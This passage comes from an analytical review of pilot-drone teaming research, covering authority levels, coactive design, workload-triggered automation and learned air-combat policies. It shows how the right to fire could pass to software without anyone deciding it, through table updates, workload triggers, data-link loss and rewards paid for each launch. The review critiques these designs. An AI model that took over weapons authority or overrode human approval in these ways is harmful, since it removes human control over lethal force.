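On this account, a drone is equal because it can work with a person, so "equal" probably describes what the drone contributes rather than its rank. A navigator, for example, can be a pilot's equal in working out a route without having the right to order an attack. But "equal" could also mean that neither side can overrule the other, and the summary by Lv and colleagues is too short to exclude that.

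Equal partners need a shared picture of the battlefield, and Lv and colleagues describe three ways to combine information from different sensors and people. Combining raw data takes a lot of bandwidth, so it suits sensors on the same aircraft. Combining features, such as a vehicle's outline or position, suits exchanges between aircraft. Combining decisions, after each side has reached its own conclusion, is mainly for teams that include the pilot. It requires a fairly intelligent drone and some way for the pilot and drone to understand each other.

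Combining conclusions can settle a disagreement without anyone having chosen who should win. Suppose that a drone's software is 90 percent confident that a missile battery is real, while the pilot thinks there is only a 30 percent chance. If they started from even odds and used independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 3.9$$

or odds of about 3.9 to 1 that the battery is real, which is 79 percent. If the team attacks anything above 75 percent, the pilot has lost the argument.

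The result also depends heavily on whether the software's confidence is justified. If the software should have reported 70 percent instead of 90, the correct combined figure is 50 percent. If a second drone analyses the same radar signal and also reports 90 percent, a program that treats the reports as independent will raise the total to 97 percent, although the team has learned nothing new. One mistake repeated by several drones can therefore outweigh the pilot's judgment. It would be safer to show the pilot each conclusion and its source, and to keep the decision to fire out of the calculation.

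### Who can do it, and who can help

Coactive design is a method for working out how people and robots depend on each other. Researchers in the United States and the Netherlands developed it to make robots behave more like teammates than like remote-controlled tools or independent machines. American military researchers have used it to plan how a Marine fire team and its unmanned systems should respond to a sudden threat.

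Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) bring the method to drones in *Coactive design of explainable agent-based task planning and deep reinforcement learning*. Their team has different kinds of drones with different abilities. Instead of concentrating on making each drone more autonomous, they want every member to understand what the others are doing and intend to do. This involves three requirements:

- **Observability:** the others can find out what a member is doing and what it knows.
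- **Predictability:** the others can anticipate its next actions well enough to plan around them.
- **Directability:** the others can influence what it does.

A designer using the method breaks a mission into subtasks and fills in an interdependence table. For each subtask, the table records how well each team member could do it and how much the others could help. The following table is an invented example for one pilot and one drone.

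| Subtask | If the drone does it | If the pilot does it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a detour around a radar | The drone can manage alone. The pilot's help is useful, because the pilot may know of other threats. | The pilot can manage, but slowly. The drone's help is useful, because it knows its own fuel. |
| Identify a missile battery | The drone can manage, but makes mistakes. The pilot's help is useful for spotting decoys. | The pilot is too far away to see the battery. The drone's help is essential, because it has the camera. |
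| Decide whether to fire | The drone can calculate the shot but can't judge whether it is justified. The pilot's help is essential. | The pilot can judge. The drone's help is essential, because it supplies the picture and the state of the weapon. |

The designer then works out what each form of help requires. To check an identification, the pilot has to observe the camera picture and the software's confidence, predict how long the drone can keep the battery in view, and direct the camera to look again from another angle. The drone's software also has to detect whether the pilot has opened the picture, because otherwise it can't distinguish a check that found nothing wrong from no check at all. For the decision to fire, the pilot has to see the current target, know when the chance to shoot will end, and be able to cancel at any time before launch.

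These requirements affect the cockpit. Lv and colleagues describe several ways for a pilot to exchange information with a drone. Augmented reality can add information to the pilot's view of the real world, and speech can carry orders and reports while leaving the pilot's hands free. The pilot could also use gestures or eye movements. A glance might be enough to direct a camera, but it would be an unsafe way to order an attack, because pilots look at many things they don't intend to attack.

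When the pilot doesn't answer, the drone can go ahead if the pilot's help is only useful, much as it would at the veto level once the time limit had passed. If the help is essential, the drone has to wait, as at the permission level. The entry for firing therefore determines whether the drone can fire without an answer, even if the designer thought of the entry only as an estimate of the drone's ability.

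That estimate will change as the software improves. If engineers find that a new version judges shots fairly well, they will update the table from "can't judge" to "can manage, but makes mistakes". The pilot's help is then useful rather than essential, and the drone is allowed to fire without it. The update to a fact about the software has also shifted authority over weapons release. A designer can prevent this by adding a separate column for who may do each subtask, which only an authorized person can change.

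### A plan people can read and a controller that learns

Wang and colleagues combine task planning by software agents with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. A task planner can present its output as steps that a pilot can read and question, such as "search the valley" and "return to the formation", but a pilot cannot read a neural network's learned weights in this way.

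They use reinforcement learning for a leader-follower problem, in which some aircraft have to follow another. A path planner takes account of enemy threats as the surroundings change. This seems a sensible division, since the part that is hardest to explain does a job whose results are easy to see. A pilot can tell that a drone has drifted out of formation without knowing which weights caused it. It would be much harder to tell from a display that a network had mistaken a lorry for a missile launcher. (Other researchers let a learned policy choose how a drone fights.)

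If one step of a readable plan is "attack the launcher", the pilot knows what the drone will do, but not why its software identified the object as a launcher. The pilot would also need to see the image, the features that led to the identification and perhaps the most likely alternative.

Engineers also use "explainable" in other senses. Lv and colleagues describe a method for training models in which two sets of variables, *A* and *x*, affect each other. Ordinary training treats them as independent, and learning of *A* can stall when most of *x* is zero. Their method accounts for this connection, which they say makes training easier to interpret, and they tested it on image-processing networks and on shrinking models. It could help an engineer build a better target recogniser, but a pilot couldn't use it to find out why the recogniser had picked a particular lorry.

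The learned policies in Wang's design also support people by giving hints or warnings. The help therefore goes in both directions, although warnings can easily become a nuisance. Suppose that 5 percent of the routes a pilot chooses pass a hidden radar, and the drone warns about 90 percent of those routes and 10 percent of the safe ones. Only about a third of its warnings would be correct:

$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1}\approx0.32$$

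A pilot might reasonably start to ignore the warnings. If each warning came with its evidence, such as the direction and strength of a radar signal, the pilot could dismiss the bad ones quickly and still take the good ones seriously.

### When a task moves to another drone

Zhang and colleagues cite the group's earlier work on changing allocations, *Dynamic task allocation for heterogeneous manned-unmanned aerial vehicle teamwork* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2018). "Heterogeneous" means that the aircraft differ. The title doesn't show what triggers a new allocation or whether a person has to approve it. Plausible triggers include the loss of a drone, a new target and a task that overruns.

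Approval matters more in a mixed team than in one with identical drones, because moving a task can also remove the help that came with it. Suppose that drone A has a camera and identifies targets correctly 80 percent of the time. The pilot checks its pictures, corrects three quarters of the mistakes and wrongly overrules 5 percent of the correct answers. Together they are right

$$0.80\times0.95+0.20\times0.75=0.91$$

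or 91 percent of the time. Then the enemy shoots down drone A, and the software gives its task to drone B, which has only a radar but is also right 80 percent of the time. An algorithm that compares the drones would rate them equally good at the task. But the pilot has no picture to check, so the team's accuracy falls to 80 percent and its error rate more than doubles.

The authorization levels would not reveal this. If firing needed permission before the change, it still does, and the pilot sees the same request with the same two buttons. But the pilot's approval is much less valuable because less evidence supports it. A designer who had filled in an interdependence table for both drones would notice the difference before the flight.

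The software might be allowed to reassign search and escort tasks freely, but need the pilot's approval to reassign an attack or to switch to a drone that gives the pilot less information to check. Requiring approval for every change would be too slow in a fight, and most changes don't need it. The request would have to include the reason approval is needed, because "Drone B will replace drone A" sounds harmless. If the pilot doesn't answer, drone B could follow the target without attacking it.

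### One scale or many forms of help

Supporters of coactive design object to levels of autonomy because a level describes how independently a machine works, when the important question in a team is how its members depend on each other. Part of the problem is that engineers usually quote a shortened version of the ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. The short version omits much of the original's detail about who requests options, selects one, approves it and starts the action, and what the computer tells the human.

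The objection is good. Two drones can both need permission to fire, while one shows its pilot a clear picture and two alternatives and the other shows only a box marked "approve". Both drones have the same level, but the first pilot has far more real control.

Levels of autonomy still specify more clearly who may act. A level that requires the pilot's permission settles what the drone may do if the pilot stays silent, whereas "the pilot supports identification" doesn't. A scale also makes it easier to define a transfer of authority. *Game-Based Human-Swarm Shared Formation Control Authority Transfer of Manned-Unmanned Aerial Team* (Huo and Duan, 2026) sets out five levels of formation autonomy and uses a game to transfer control of the formation between the pilot and the swarm. This control covers how the aircraft fly together, so transferring it wouldn't in itself give the swarm the right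 to fire.

They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a choice and the other then makes its best response. The order of moves can determine the result, as in this invented game, where each cell gives the pilot's score first and the swarm's second.

| | Swarm keeps formation | Swarm spreads out |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot controls closely | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Pilot controls loosely | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

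If the pilot goes first, close control is the best choice, because the swarm's best response is to keep formation and the pilot scores 3. If the swarm goes first, it spreads out, the pilot's best response is loose control, and the swarm scores 3. The abilities and scores are the same in both cases. The game's designer has to decide who goes first and what the swarm's score measures, and both choices affect how much authority the pilot has.

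A designer could combine levels with mutual support by using the interdependence table to plan how the pilot and drone help each other, and a separate rule to settle disagreements. For weapons release, the rule could also let the drone object to the pilot's order, for example if it detects a signal from a friendly aircraft.

Suppose that a team considers 100 shots, of which 90 are justified and 10 are mistakes. The pilot approves 95 percent of the justified shots and 20 percent of the mistaken ones. The drone's software approves 90 percent and 30 percent. If their errors are independent, three possible rules give these results:

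| Rule | Justified shots fired, of 90 | Mistaken shots fired, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot decides alone | 86 | 2.0 |
| Both must approve | 77 | 0.6 |
| Approval from either is enough | 90 | 4.4 |

Requiring both approvals prevents most of the mistaken shots, though it also prevents nine justified ones. That may be too many if the team is defending itself from missiles, but the tradeoff seems worthwhile near civilians. Letting the pilot overrule the drone's objection after seeing the reason for it would recover some of the justified shots. In practice, requiring both approvals would probably help less than this, since both judgements may rely on the same camera and their errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

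The last two rules have opposite effects when the link fails, although either could be described as equal partnership. If the pilot and the drone must both approve a shot, the drone can't fire without the pilot, but if approval from either is enough, it can fire alone. Its software would approve three of the ten mistaken shots.

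## Experiments that tie the division of work to the pilot's workload

An interdependence table records how well a pilot can check a picture or judge a shot, but that ability changes from minute to minute. A pilot who easily spots a decoy while cruising may miss it while escaping from a missile. Several Chinese groups have therefore tried to measure the pilot's workload and adjust the division of work as the workload changes.

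A system that divides work according to the pilot's workload has to measure something about the pilot, such as heart rate, and estimate whether the pilot is overloaded or soon will be. It then chooses a function to hand to the machine, and later returns it to the pilot. Most published work concentrates on the measurement and the estimate. The choice of function gets less attention, although it determines which decisions the pilot gives up.

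### Heartbeats, brain waves and an automation level

In *Dynamic function allocation method for aircraft cockpit based on operator functional state* (2015), Bi, Zhang and Bao of Northwestern Polytechnical University use two body measures, HRV2 and TLI2, to trigger changes in a cockpit. HRV normally stands for heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which tends to fall during mental effort. TLI is presumably a task load index calculated from brain waves. The usual version divides the strength of slow theta waves at the front of the head by that of alpha waves further back, and tends to rise with effort.

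Fuzzy logic then sets the level of automation. Unlike a fuzzy cognitive map, it uses if-then rules, and a reading can belong partly to two categories. In an invented example with two rules, automation should be at level 8 if variability is low and the load index is high, and at level 5 if both are normal. Each rule is weighted by how well the weaker of its two conditions is met, and the result is the weighted average of the two levels.

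| Pilot | Strength of the "overloaded" rule | Strength of the "normal" rule | Automation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| Busier | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Strained | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.0 |

On the ten-level scale that Liu, Chen and Kong used, the machine needs the human's permission to act at level 5, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action. At level 7 of such scales, the machine usually acts and informs the human afterwards. As the level rises from 5 to 7, the strained pilot therefore loses first the right to approve an action and then the chance to stop it, and nobody decides on either change. In their abstract, Bi and colleagues don't list the functions that move between pilot and machine or mention weapons.

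They checked the method in MATLAB, a program for numerical calculation. Such a check can show that the rules turn plausible inputs into plausible levels, but not that a pilot with those readings needs help or flies better after getting it.

Heart rate and brain waves also don't identify which task is straining the pilot. *A Dynamic Function Allocation Method Based on Mental Workload Model*, a Chinese patent listed by PatSnap, comes closer by recording what the pilot does. It logs each operation, such as raising the nose or increasing the throttle, and rates it by the kind of thinking involved, its duration, the attention it takes and the type of information. It then uses fuzzy logic again to estimate workload from these ratings. This method needs no electrodes, but it may underestimate the workload of a pilot who is sitting still and thinking hard about whether to shoot.

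### Two electrodes that disagree

In *Event-related potential characteristics of human/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative commanders*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of workload in the brain responses of people commanding crewed and uncrewed aircraft. An event-related potential is a brief change in voltage on the scalp after an event such as a tone or a new symbol. The P200 and P300 are positive waves that arrive roughly 200 and 300 milliseconds after the event, and researchers link both to attention.

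The tables compare the same 17 people at low and high workload. None of the four comparisons listed for the P200 is statistically significant. Two of the six for the P300 are, both at the front of the head. The P300 value was higher under high workload at electrode F3, on the left (p = 0.033), and lower at F4, on the right (p = 0.026).

A trigger based only on F3 would therefore raise automation when one based only on F4 would lower it. The two results may also be due to chance. Six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold produce at least one false positive about 26 percent of the time, and neither result would be significant under the simplest correction for running six tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.8 percent.

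According to *Cross-Task Consistency of Electroencephalography-Based Mental Workload Indicators*, a harder main task shrinks the P300 that follows tones in a side task, because less attention is left for them, but enlarges the P300 that follows events in the main task. An engineer therefore has to know which event evoked the P300 before using its size. This does not obviously explain why the left and right of the head differ.

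The same paper also rejects requiring people to respond to side-task tones in safety-critical work, because responding disrupts the main task. *Analysis of P300 Evoked Potentials to Determine Pilot Cognitive States* gives a more optimistic account. It describes simulator studies in which pilots' P300 responses to tones became smaller and later during difficult manoeuvres, and NASA work in which such signals guided automation. It also notes that results varied with the task and the pilot's strategy.

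*Multimodal Assessment of Pilot Cognitive Workload Using ECG and Eye-Tracking Features* proposes heart and eye measurements instead of brain recordings, which are easily disturbed outside the laboratory.

Yan and colleagues measure workload but don't transfer any function to a machine. Engineers can also use workload measurements to improve the cockpit without changing how authority is divided. Zhang Xinyue, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared keys, touch gestures and voice commands on an interface for controlling drones. Touch and voice did significantly better than keys on measures of behaviour and eye movement and in participants' ratings. Touch gestures worked best for moving and closing windows, and a mixture of touch and voice worked best for switching between them. A pilot who finds the right window faster has more time to judge a target, without giving up any decisions. Qu, Chen and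 colleagues (2026) also evaluate displays for manned-unmanned teams in *A study on design and multimodal evaluation of intuitive interfaces*.

### Five drone pilots and a spinning aircraft

The most informative Chinese experiment on this subject comes from AVIC's Flight Automatic Control Research Institute in Xi'an. *System Architecture and Evaluation Method of Human-machine Collaboration in Flight Control System*, by Che, Chen and colleagues, describes a test in which five trained drone pilots tried to recover a simulated drone from a spin.

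The researchers built the flight model from wind-tunnel tests of a specific aircraft, including tests of how it spins. Each participant had three practice flights. In a test run, the drone flew level for a random time between one and five minutes, until a disturbance pushed it past its stall angle, where the wing loses much of its lift. The pilot then tried to recover by following on-screen prompts.

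Each pilot flew four runs in each of two conditions. In one, the pilot had only the screen for help. In the other, the computer blended the pilot's commands with those of a control algorithm, using a coefficient fixed in advance.

| Participant | Workload, screen only | Workload, blended control | Recoveries, screen only | Recoveries, blended control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.33 | 59.33 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
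| 2 | 79.67 | 59.16 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 3 | 66.67 | 56.33 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 77.33 | 10 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | 71 | 52.67 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All | 75.4 on average | 47.5 on average | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Recoveries rose from one in 20 to 19 in 20, a gain too large to dismiss even with five people. Che and colleagues don't mention varying the order of the conditions, so some of the gain could be practice, but practice seems unlikely to account for all of it.

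The workload result is less certain because one person, participant 4, accounts for nearly half of the total drop, with a score that fell from 77 to 10. Without that participant, the average falls from 74.9 to 56.9, a smaller but still clear improvement.

The scores come from a modified version of the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, their own performance and frustration. In the standard version, they also compare the six items in pairs and choose the one that mattered more each time. There are 15 pairs, so the overall score is

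$$W=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

where *r* is the rating of an item from 0 to 100 and *w* the number of times the person chose it.

Two of the six items, performance and frustration, depend heavily on whether the pilot succeeded. Suppose a pilot chose them a combined five times out of 15, and both ratings fall from 90 to 15 because the drone no longer crashes. The overall score drops by 25 points, most of the average drop in the experiment, even if the flying is as demanding as before. Che and colleagues publish only the overall scores, so readers cannot tell how much mental demand changed.

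It's also unclear how much the pilots contributed. A simple blend of two commands is

$$u=\lambda u_h+(1-\lambda)u_m$$

where *u<sub>h</sub>* is the human's command, *u<sub>m</sub>* the machine's and λ the human's share. If the pilot applies full rudder in the wrong direction (−1) and the algorithm applies full rudder in the right one (+1), a human share of 0.3 gives +0.4, and the aircraft gets some correct rudder despite the pilot. With a share of 0.7, it gets −0.4. The paper doesn't give the coefficient, and it has no third condition in which the algorithm flew alone. If the algorithm would have recovered all 20 times by itself, the pilot was a hindrance.

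The division of work was fixed in this experiment, and the researchers measured workload only to find out whether the help had worked. A questionnaire couldn't have triggered a change during the spin, because the pilot fills it in afterwards. Che and colleagues were wary of eye trackers and pulse sensors because wearing them can affect the result, although the same institute has since contributed to *Research on Pilot Workload Identification Based on EEG* (2026).

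The blending applied only to flying commands, and no weapon was involved. It wouldn't transfer easily to weapons, because a missile is either fired or not. A designer would have to choose a share of control at which the right to fire passed from one side to the other, so authority would change suddenly at that point even though the scale looked smooth.

### Learning when to help an airline pilot

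Airliners with one pilot instead of two pose a similar problem. *A dynamic function allocation method for single pilot operations in commercial aircraft*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, describes a system that raises automation when workload is high and lowers it when workload is low. The researchers come from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, China Eastern Airlines and the Civil Aviation University of China.

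Lowering automation matters because bored pilots stop paying attention. *Enhancing Pilot-Autopilot Collaboration in Cruising Operations Through Task Allocation* examines this problem with 24 cadet pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, who flew with full automation, without autothrust, and by hand.

Luo and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and the probabilities that connect them, to predict how well the pilot and aircraft will perform together. In an invented example, performance deteriorates in 10 percent of approaches, and the pilot answers air traffic control late in 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. One late answer therefore raises the probability of deterioration from 10 to 40 percent, and the system could take over a checklist before performance deteriorates. The researchers report that their trigger acts earlier than existing ones without intruding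 on the pilot.

Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, chooses what to change. The program keeps a score *Q* for each action *a* in each situation *s* and updates it after each attempt:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here *r* is the reward, α is how fast the program learns, γ is the weight it gives later rewards, and *s′* and *a′* are the next situation and the actions available in it. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0, and the reward is 0.8 when the automation runs the checklist and 0.6 when the pilot does. If both scores start at zero, three attempts at each option bring them to 0.70 and 0.53, so the program learns to have the automation run the checklist.

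The reward includes the performance predicted by the Bayesian network, so the program can learn without waiting for real failures, which are rare. But if the network overrates automated checklists, perhaps because it doesn't account for what pilots overlook when they no longer read the items themselves, the program will still learn to favor them. The system also keeps refining its strategy, so a pilot's expectations about when it will step in may become outdated. The British PACT scheme avoided this problem by having pilots agree to the triggers before the flight.

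Luo and colleagues tested the method in a low-fidelity simulator, using physiological measurements and participants' self-assessments. They report that it was effective, but their abstract includes no numerical results.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed multi-agent coalition task allocation strategy for single pilot operation mode*, had already applied machine learning to task allocation in single-pilot airliners. Their six tasks include watching the route, confirming severe weather, planning a way around it and cruising automatically, and each needs two to four participants. A neural-network method achieved better maximum and minimum values than ordinary Q-learning on all six. These values measure the quality of the allocations rather than the pilot's workload.

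### Five percent a second

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give unusually specific timings for a transfer of work in *Aviation man-machine cooperative task allocation system and method*, a patent application from the China National Aeronautical Radio Electronics Research Institute. Their system combines body measurements with the pilot's flight history and personal characteristics. A neural network designed for sequences forecasts the pilot's mental load in a rolling five-second window. If it predicts an overload within the next five to ten seconds, the system re-ranks the tasks by safety, urgency and complexity, and the autopilot begins to take over.

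The autopilot's share of control rises by 5 percentage points a second, and falls by 3 a second once the pilot's workload has dropped. A full takeover from manual flight therefore takes 20 seconds, and a full return to manual flight takes about 33. Because the warning comes at most ten seconds before the overload, the autopilot has between 25 and 50 percent of control when the overload begins, and needs another 10 to 15 seconds to take the rest. This pace is reasonable for cruising but far too slow when a pilot has just noticed a missile.

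The pilot receives a spoken message and a coded vibration in the control column within half a second of a task switch. The claims don't include a way for the pilot to refuse the switch. They cover the autopilot and the order of tasks, but no weapons function. However, the background section lists the distribution of threats and radar signals among the things that burden a pilot, so the inventors seem to have had military flying at least partly in mind.

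The rates stated in the patent claim may also never have been tested on a pilot, because a claim sets out what the inventors want to protect, not test results.

### A third crew member in a German helicopter

The University of the Bundeswehr in Munich has worked for years on workload-triggered systems like the German one that Lv and colleagues cite. In *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, Brand and Schulte (2021) describe a version they tested with military helicopter pilots. One pilot flies while the other, the commander, plans the mission and directs several reconnaissance drones. The software acts like a reserved third crew member.

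The software estimates workload from the tasks each pilot is doing, which it infers from eye tracking, button presses, control movements and speech. For every task, it stores the demand on eight mental resources, such as taking in spatial information by eye, thinking about words or using the hands. Two tasks that compete for the same resource add more load than two that don't. During one take-off, for example, the pilot was also looking for the helicopter's position on a map, and both tasks relied heavily on spatial vision.

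The software can therefore identify which tasks are causing an overload, which a heart monitor can't. It also uses the mission plan to predict overloads. Three things can trigger the software: a predicted or current overload, a task the crew has neglected, and a critical event such as a threat to a drone.

It then asks how little help will do:

1. If the crew is already dealing with the problem, it leaves them alone.
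2. If they aren't but could cope, it draws their attention to the problem.
3. If one more task would be too much, it simplifies the work, for instance by offering a solution behind a single button or raising the level of automation.
4. If they can't cope and the risk is high or extreme, it does the task itself and announces this aloud.

In one mission, the commander forgot to send a drone to scout the next part of the helicopter's route. The software predicted an overload and raised the automation of the mission planner, which proposed the missing order. Because the matter was urgent, the software also accepted the proposal. The pilot rated this as very helpful, but it removed the human approval step when the commander was busiest.

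In another example, a pilot leaving a landing zone under threat in a heavily loaded helicopter hadn't finished the after-take-off checklist, which activates the electronic warfare system, so the software completed the checklist. This protective function is the closest the evaluation comes to combat. The system intervened in 37 types of task, including landing checks and route planning, and none of the examples involves firing a weapon.

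Brand and Schulte went through 45 interventions with the crews:

| Crews' judgement | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| The type of help suited the situation | 93% |
| The intervention was useful | 87% |
| They felt supported | 84% |
| They clearly understood the type of help | 78% |
| The timing was appropriate | 78% |
| They had enough time to solve the problem | 67% |
| It did too little | 14% |
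| It took away too much work | 11% |

These are good ratings from people who know the job, but the study had few participants and no flights without the system for comparison, as the researchers acknowledge. They report that the system prevented the total loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. In roughly ten of the 45 cases, the crew didn't clearly understand what kind of help they were getting, and Brand and Schulte suggest announcing changes in advance.

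### False alarms and handing work back

Even an accurate workload monitor makes many mistakes if it checks often. *CLNet* (2026), a system from Beihang University, recognised pilots' mental load from brain, heart and muscle signals with 95.1 percent accuracy on the developers' own data. At one check every five seconds, the same accuracy would produce about 35 wrong readings an hour. If the mistakes were independent, waiting for three matching readings would cut the wrong switches to about one in 12 hours. But the third reading comes ten seconds after the first, which would use up all the warning time given in the patent application. Mistakes also tend to come in runs, because a loose electrode, for example, can affect every reading until it is fixed.

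A system can measure a pilot's state correctly and still give unwanted help. Schwerd and Schulte (2022), in *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement*, used eye tracking to detect when a fighter pilot had missed information and trigger an alert. The three pilots who tried the system liked it in realistic missions, but it was no use when they wanted to concentrate on one task. An eye tracker can detect that a pilot hasn't looked at the fuel display, but not that the pilot has decided to check it later.

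The harm from unnecessary help also depends on the level of threat. In *Experimental Evaluation of an Adaptive Planning Assistance System*, German Air Force pilots directing drones rated three kinds of help (a hint, a simplification and a takeover) in four threat situations. They disliked strong interventions when the threat was low. Pilots who get too many such interventions may turn the system off. A review of adaptive automation by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, treats both such disuse and misuse as risks, and recommends making automation more transparent.

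Rapid switching is a different problem, and it can occur with perfect measurements. Suppose that a pilot's load is 85, the limit is 80, and handing over route planning reduces it by 15. The load falls to 70, which is below the limit, so the system returns the planning, the load goes back to 85, and the cycle starts again. To stop this, the system should return the task only when the load is below 65, so that the pilot stays under 80 after getting it back. The general rule is

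$$L_{\text{return}}<L_{\text{take}}-\Delta$$

where Δ is the relief that the handover provided. This requires knowing how much each task contributes, which the German approach estimates and a heart monitor alone can't.

The patent application's gradual transfer avoids sudden jumps, but the autopilot's share of control could drift upward. If the forecast alternates between ten seconds of overload and ten seconds of calm, the autopilot gains 50 points and then loses 30. Starting from manual flight, its share goes to 50, 20, 70, 40, 90 and 60, then swings between 70 and 100. At those rates, any pilot whose forecast exceeds the limit more than three eighths of the time will gradually lose nearly all manual control. The inventors allow the threshold to change, which could help, but the claims don't specify a separate threshold for returning control to the pilot.

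When a function returns to the pilot, the pilot may no longer know its state. A drone handed back after a minute may be on a new route with less fuel, following a different vehicle. The slower return in the patent application gives the pilot some time to catch up. *Research progress on key technologies for human factors design* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists three things that can go wrong when control of a drone passes between ground stations: the two sides are in different modes, their control settings don't match, or they fail to communicate. All three could happen between a pilot and a drone's software. Che and colleagues note, from work on an assistant for recreational pilots, that a new safety system can make pilots less careful and lead them into riskier manoeuvres.

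Each handover also adds to the pilot's work. If the monitor registers that effort as further overload, it may hand over something else.

### If the trigger reached the weapons

Weapons release is not among the functions named in these experiments and designs. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich has addressed it separately, and its publication list includes a 2025 conference paper by Friedrich and Schulte on situational awareness and moral judgement in "weaponized" teaming missions.

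Workload would be a particularly bad trigger for transferring the right to fire. Judging whether an object is a missile battery or a lorry takes a lot of thought, so a workload monitor would tend to register an overload while the pilot was considering the shot. A system that relieved the pilot of the most demanding task would then take over the decision because the pilot was thinking hard about it. In the 2008 simulation's terms, it could also switch weapons from permission to veto, so that they fired unless the pilot objected, just as the pilot's answers were getting slower.

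The same trigger could protect the pilot's authority if the designer excluded weapons from the functions it can transfer to the software. Whenever an attack needed approval, the software would take over route planning, fuel checks and radio messages, giving the pilot more time to look at the target. Brand and Schulte's system can already do most of what this requires, because it predicts busy periods from the mission plan and identifies which tasks compete with each other.

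With an unmanned wingman, some of the functions that would shift between pilot and automation are on a different aircraft from the pilot and the sensors, which isn't the case in these cockpit systems. A drone that changes its own level of automation according to the pilot's workload would have to receive that information over the data link. If the link failed, the effect would depend on how the software handles missing data, as it does with the pilot's input to a fuzzy cognitive map. If the software treats missing data as a sign that the pilot can't respond, the drone's automation would rise as soon as jamming began. Che and colleagues mention a more cautious arrangement from remote-controlled robots, which follow a pre-programmed response such as returning to base when they lose the signal.

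## Learned air-combat policies in which the drone chooses its actions

A workload-triggered system starts with a pilot who does most of the work, and hands some of it to a machine when the pilot has too much to do. Researchers who train software for air combat usually start from the opposite end. In their simulations the drone makes its own decisions from the first second, and the pilot is often just a formula or another program. (The explainable planner of 2020 from the National University of Defense Technology was more modest, and used learning only to make aircraft follow a leader.)

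These simulations are informative about weapons release because their programmers must specify what triggers a launch. The software may choose to fire, just as it chooses to turn. Alternatively, the missile may launch automatically once the aircraft are in the right positions, or the drone may have to request a human's approval and wait.

### How a policy learns to fire

Reinforcement learning, which the single-pilot airliner system used to choose what to automate, can also train a *policy*, a function that takes in the current situation (the state) and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. The program plays through many simulated fights and adjusts the policy to increase its total reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning With Application to Air Confrontation Intelligent Decision-Making* (Li, Han and Wang, 2020) gives the usual argument for using deep reinforcement learning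 in manned-unmanned teams, which is that deep learning can represent a complicated situation and reinforcement learning can find the best decision in it. "Decision-making" in the title could cover manoeuvres, targets, firing or all of these, so the title doesn't show who fires.

A common training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy in small steps. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

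where *A* is how much better an action turned out than expected, and ρ is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. The "clip" removes any incentive to push ρ further than ε from 1 in a single update. Suppose that ε is 0.2, and that in some situation the policy fires 10 percent of the time. If firing turns out well, the update has no reason to raise that figure beyond 12 percent. But ten such updates in a row could bring it to 62 percent. Nobody has to decide that the drone should fire in that situation, because the habit grows out of the rewards.

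### Rewards for pulling the trigger

In *Research on air combat decision algorithm based on proximal policy optimization*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023) at AVIC's aircraft design institute in Shenyang apply proximal policy optimization to simulated air combat. Each side has one crewed aircraft with four missiles and four drones with two missiles each. Every simulated second, each aircraft's neural network receives 331 numbers describing the ten aircraft, their missiles and the time, and returns 12 numbers. Six of these set the position to fly to, the speed and the load on the aircraft. The other six determine whether to launch a missile and at which of the five enemy aircraft.

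Weapons release is therefore a separate output in this model, and the machine controls it from the start. A fifth network controls the crewed aircraft instead of a pilot. That aircraft differs from the drones mainly in carrying more missiles and in being worth more, because its side is defeated if it is lost.

The rewards for a drone include the following:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Its missile destroys the enemy's crewed aircraft | +5 |
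| Its missile destroys an enemy drone | +1 |
| It fires at the enemy's crewed aircraft | +0.5 |
| It fires at an enemy drone | +0.1 |
| It helps guide a missile already in the air | +0.01 or +0.02 |
| The enemy destroys it | −1 |

A drone that fires both its missiles at the enemy's crewed aircraft earns one point even if both miss, which offsets the point it loses if it is then shot down. The Shenyang researchers add these intermediate rewards to guide training and scale them so that they shouldn't dominate the final result, but the drone still earns something for every launch and nothing for holding fire. It gets no penalty for shooting at the wrong aircraft because its target list contains only enemies, so in effect every aircraft has been identified before the simulation begins.

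Rewards are also easy to get wrong. The researchers want to reward a drone for approaching an enemy that threatens the crewed aircraft, but their published formula, 0.005 × [*D*(*t*) − *D*(*t* − 1)], is positive when the distance *D* grows. This is presumably a misprint, but a network trained on the formula as printed would learn to fly away from the enemy.

After 800 training fights against a program with fixed rules, the networks won 70 to 80 percent of their test fights against the same program, so some of their success may come from learning its fixed behavior. For the first five minutes, the program's crewed aircraft circles while its drones climb and advance. Then they all head for the other side's crewed aircraft. The program fires whenever an enemy comes within range, subject to limits on missiles per target, whereas the networks learned when to fire.

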